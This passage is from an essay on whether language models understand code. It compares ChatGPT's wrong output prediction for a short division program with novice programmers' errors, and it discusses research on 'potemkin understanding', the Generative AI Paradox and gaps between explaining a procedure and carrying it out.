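| Prestructural | A serious misconception, or an idea that has nothing to do with programming | `len(value)` is the size of the number |
| Unistructural | A grasp of some parts, often with a guess about the rest | The handler is for division by zero, so 0 probably triggers it |
| Multistructural | A grasp of every part, but not of how they relate | A description of each line, or a trace by hand |
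| Relational | The parts form a whole, which the reader uses to answer | The length is never zero when the division happens, so the handler never runs |
| Extended abstract | A connection to something beyond the problem | Beginners' programs often guard against the wrong error |

Lister and colleagues gave 108 students a short piece of Java code in their final exam and asked them to explain it "in plain English". The code compares each number in a list with the next one to check whether the list is in order. Half the students described how the code works, often line by line, without saying what it is for. A third gave its purpose, as did seven of eight computer science teachers.

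Some students may have thought the examiners wanted a description of each line. *Going SOLO to assess novice programmers*, which analyzes exam answers from 120 students, tested this with a less ambiguous instruction, and many still described only the parts. ChatGPT's explanation would also count as multistructural, but Savelka and colleagues had asked it to explain the code line by line, so its answer doesn't show whether it could have given the code's purpose.

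People usually learn to trace code before they can understand it as a whole. *On the Cognitive Development of the Novice Programmer* (Lister, 2020) describes three stages: novices at first can't trace code, then can trace it but do little else, and only later can reason about it more abstractly. *The Neglected Middle Novice Programmer* is about the middle stage, when Lister says people can execute code by hand but can't reason about its goal.

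This order gives the third step some support. A person who can explain why the handler never runs has probably already learned to trace code, so they should have no trouble with the input 0. Someone at the middle stage could also get 0.0 by tracing, without noticing that the handler is useless. ChatGPT may instead have predicted the output from the handler's apparent purpose, without tracing the code.

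Experienced programmers sometimes do this too. In another of Lister and colleagues' questions, a loop counts the numbers that two sorted lists share. The lists are 1, 2, 4, 7 and 1, 2, 5, 7, so they share three numbers. But the loop works backwards and stops before it compares the first pair, so the count is 2. In an earlier study, 65% of students answered correctly and 21% chose 3.

When eight teachers thought aloud while solving the same problem, five answered it by working out what the code was for. Two of those five missed the early stop and got the answer wrong, although they clearly understood loops and lists and could surely have explained every line. This is a small counterexample to the strict form of the third step, and the code is harder than ChatGPT's five lines.

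### Which errors models share with students

Lehtinen and colleagues compared the mistakes GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made on questions about code with those students typically make, and found that some were very similar. GPT-3.5 mistook Python's built-in function `sum` for a variable, and 21 of the 291 engineering students made the same kind of mistake with functions such as `print` and `float`. Like students, the models lost track of details in longer runs, misread questions, or gave explanations too general to support an answer.

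Other mistakes are less typical of people. The models sometimes numbered the same lines differently in a single answer or chose an option that their own explanation contradicted.

ChatGPT's answer to the original question doesn't clearly belong to either group. A student in a hurry could easily choose B too. Choosing B while also giving two correct responses is unusual, but nobody has reported how often students do this.

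### Broader claims about explaining and using

Savelka and colleagues cite earlier research that also found a gap between knowing a rule and using it. In that research, GPT-3 could answer questions about the order of operations in arithmetic, such as whether multiplication comes before addition, but failed questions that required applying it. Several researchers have since based general claims about language models on such gaps.

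*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get most questions about haikus wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake.

To make this precise, they take X to be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that assigns 1 to the texts in X that it treats as valid and 0 to the others, and f\* is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a smallest possible set S of texts with this property:

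if a person's interpretation f agrees with f\* on every text in S, then f = f\*.

A model has "potemkin understanding" if its interpretation agrees with f\* on all of S but differs from it elsewhere. The name refers to Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. In these terms, the third step is the claim that a correct explanation and a correct program together form a keystone for the division program. The studies of students show that a working program alone is not a keystone.

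Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones, asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Their definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to classify examples of the concepts, generate new ones, and edit existing ones. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then wrote lines that didn't rhyme.

The "potemkin rate" is the failure rate on these tasks for concepts that the model had defined correctly. For classification, where guessing would be right half the time, the researchers doubled the failure rate so that guessing would give 1:

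| Model | Classification, as reported | Classification, share wrong | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | about 25% | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | about 27% | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | about 24% | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| All seven models | 0.55 | about 28% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The overall classification rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models got about 28% of the examples wrong. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, halves the study's scaled figures for this reason. The failure rates for generation and editing don't need this correction, and 40% is high for models that had just defined the concept correctly.

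The comparison with people is much weaker. The definition of a potemkin depends on which misunderstandings people can have, but the researchers didn't give people the same tasks. Instead, they give examples of mistakes that they judge no one who understood the concept would make. Many teachers have met students who can recite a definition but not use it, so a definition may be a poor keystone for people too. When the researchers also required correct answers to several classification questions, the models did only modestly better on ten further questions, which partly answers this objection.

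The formal definition is also strict, because a single wrong judgement makes f differ from f\*. A person who miscounts the syllables in one line would fail this standard even if they know what a haiku is. A model that gives different answers to the same question on different attempts doesn't have one fixed interpretation to compare with f\*.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) compares writing with answering questions. It proposes that models learn to produce expert-looking work without needing to understand it, whereas people usually need the understanding first. If g is a score for producing work on some task t, and u a score for understanding it, the hypothesis is

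if g(human, t) = g(model, t), then u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε,

where ε is a reasonably large gap. In other words, a person who writes as well as the model should understand clearly more.

The paper tests understanding partly by having models choose the right response from a list. On 10 of 13 language datasets, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did better than people at producing responses but worse at choosing them, and on 7 of those, both models did. In a test on summaries of news articles, GPT-4 always chose correctly when the wrong options were off-topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People remained accurate with both kinds. The wrong option "Very bad input..." is tempting in much the same way as the subtly wrong summaries.

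The paper also asks models about texts they have written themselves. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years sketching designs for a house, but then claimed that they had sketched only one design. People answered questions about the models' texts more accurately than the models did. But the paper didn't test people on their own writing; it assumes they would score almost perfectly. Beginners' answers about their own code show that this assumption can be badly wrong, at least for non-experts. None of the 13 datasets is about programming, so the paper doesn't show how large the gap is for code.

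The claim that comes closest to ChatGPT's case is in Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*. When asked directly, Claude Sonnet 4 said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked how to compare decimals, it gave a correct method and even used the same two numbers as an example, this time concluding that 9.90 is larger. Zhang calls such a gap between explaining a procedure and carrying it out "computational split-brain syndrome", and attributes it to three features of language models:

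- A token's internal representation mixes its uses in many contexts. The model may therefore treat 9.11 partly as a software version, and version 9.11 does come after 9.9.
- The network's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, approximate operations such as multiplication instead of computing them exactly.
- Learning to predict the next token doesn't connect the description of a procedure with its execution.

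The last point fits ChatGPT's mismatch well. But Zhang also argues that scale, training data and prompting don't cause the problem, which is hard to reconcile with later results. GPT-4 answered the original question correctly, and training on program traces made Meta's smaller models much better at predicting outputs. The limits on exact computation also matter less for short programs, because a network can represent any finite table of inputs and outputs, including all divisions of one-digit numbers.

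Zhang's evidence for separate pathways is also limited. It comes partly from t-SNE, which flattens a network's internal values into a two-dimensional picture. Zhang acknowledges that such pictures can miss relevant structure. Two groups of points can look separate even if the network uses them together.

### Older models and answers without working

One reply to all these claims is that they describe older models. *The Generative AI Paradox* tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and most of the models in the Potemkin study are from 2024. Current models no longer fail the division question or others like it, so the original mismatch is not evidence about them.

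However, similar gaps remained in the first reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model among the seven in the table, had the lowest failure rate on classification but tied for the highest on editing. More recently, *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) asked models to set out the physical rules of invented worlds as an organized system. GPT-5.5 passed every check of the rules' content in all five trials, including a stage with numerical predictions, but in three trials its rules as a whole were repetitive or badly connected. This is a milder problem than ChatGPT's, because GPT-5.5 could both state and use the rules.

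Another reply is that a wrong immediate answer may reflect the test conditions rather than a lack of ability. People also fail long puzzles without pen and paper, as critics of an Apple study on reasoning models pointed out in VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not*. If researchers let people take notes but make models answer at once, the comparison is unfair. Current models do far better on longer programs when they can reason first, which supports this reply.

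This argument is less convincing for the division program, because a person can count one character without paper. Some errors also persist when the model writes out its steps, such as GPT-4's misreading of the faulty bracket checker. Even if a model has the ability, a student who relies on its quick answer doesn't benefit from that ability.

Another question is whether success with written steps counts as understanding. Zhang treats these steps as working around the network's limits rather than removing them. On that view, a model that needs a chain of thought to find the length of a string still lacks something a competent programmer has. But people also work around their limits by writing down steps, and someone who needs to write down the remainders in long division can still understand the method.

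The disagreement is partly about whether to judge a single pass through the network or the whole process by which a model reaches its answer. Written steps are outside help to a single pass, but they count as part of the model's ability when the whole process is judged, provided that they contribute to the answer and don't just justify it afterwards. Judging the whole process is closer to how teachers judge students, and it is fairer for comparing models with people. By that standard, the published case leaves ChatGPT's ability untested, because nobody reported what it would have answered after working through the program.

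### A set of abilities or one model of the program

How much the original failure matters also depends on what understanding is. On one account, understanding is a set of abilities, so a person understands the program to the extent that they can describe it, write it, trace it, predict its output and say when the handler runs. ChatGPT had some of these abilities and may have lacked others, which is no more paradoxical than being able to read a language but not speak it.

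On this account, the conclusion of the five-step argument is about how closely the abilities are correlated. Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen note from earlier research that people who can explain or trace code are more likely to be able to write similar code. Still, many students can do one without the other. The correlation may be even weaker in language models, so an evaluator should test the ability that matters instead of inferring it from another.

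On the other account, understanding a program means having a single mental model of it and using that model for every task. Someone who thinks that "0" has length 0 should then make consistent mistakes when explaining, writing or predicting. A correct explanation followed by a wrong prediction counts more heavily against this kind of understanding, because it suggests that the two responses came from different sources.

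In a similar test, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether it was a true example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so in only about 2%. These figures are half the published scores, because the researchers doubled the rates here too.

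DeepSeek-R1 nevertheless failed 39% of the generation tasks for concepts it had defined correctly. If it rarely disagreed with its own examples, it probably accepted many of the faulty ones as correct. Its errors would then be more like those of the person with the 5-8-5 haiku, who is wrong but consistent. However, the generation tasks had extra constraints, so the model may have understood some concepts and failed only to meet the constraints.

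Reasoning models look less consistent in another test from the same study. The models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. They also graded answers that they had deliberately made slightly wrong. By this test, about 33% of o3-mini's grades were wrong, as were about 25% of DeepSeek-R1's. A model that is consistent on one kind of task may therefore be inconsistent on another.

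The researchers regard a wrong grade as a failure of understanding even when the answer was right. In their example, Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked this answer as wrong. The correct answer is evidence that Claude can answer such questions. But if it had used a single correct model of family relationships both to answer and to grade, it should have recognized the answer as right.

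Testing the division program on a few more inputs would help to tell these possibilities apart. A person who confuses the length of a number with its value would expect the program to divide each input by itself, and so would predict 1.0 for 22 and 7 and the error message for 0. If ChatGPT had given the correct outputs for 22 and 7, 11.0 and 7.0, but still predicted the message for 0, this confusion could not explain its mistake. It would have been able to apply the rule it had described, and failed to do so only where the handler made a different answer plausible.
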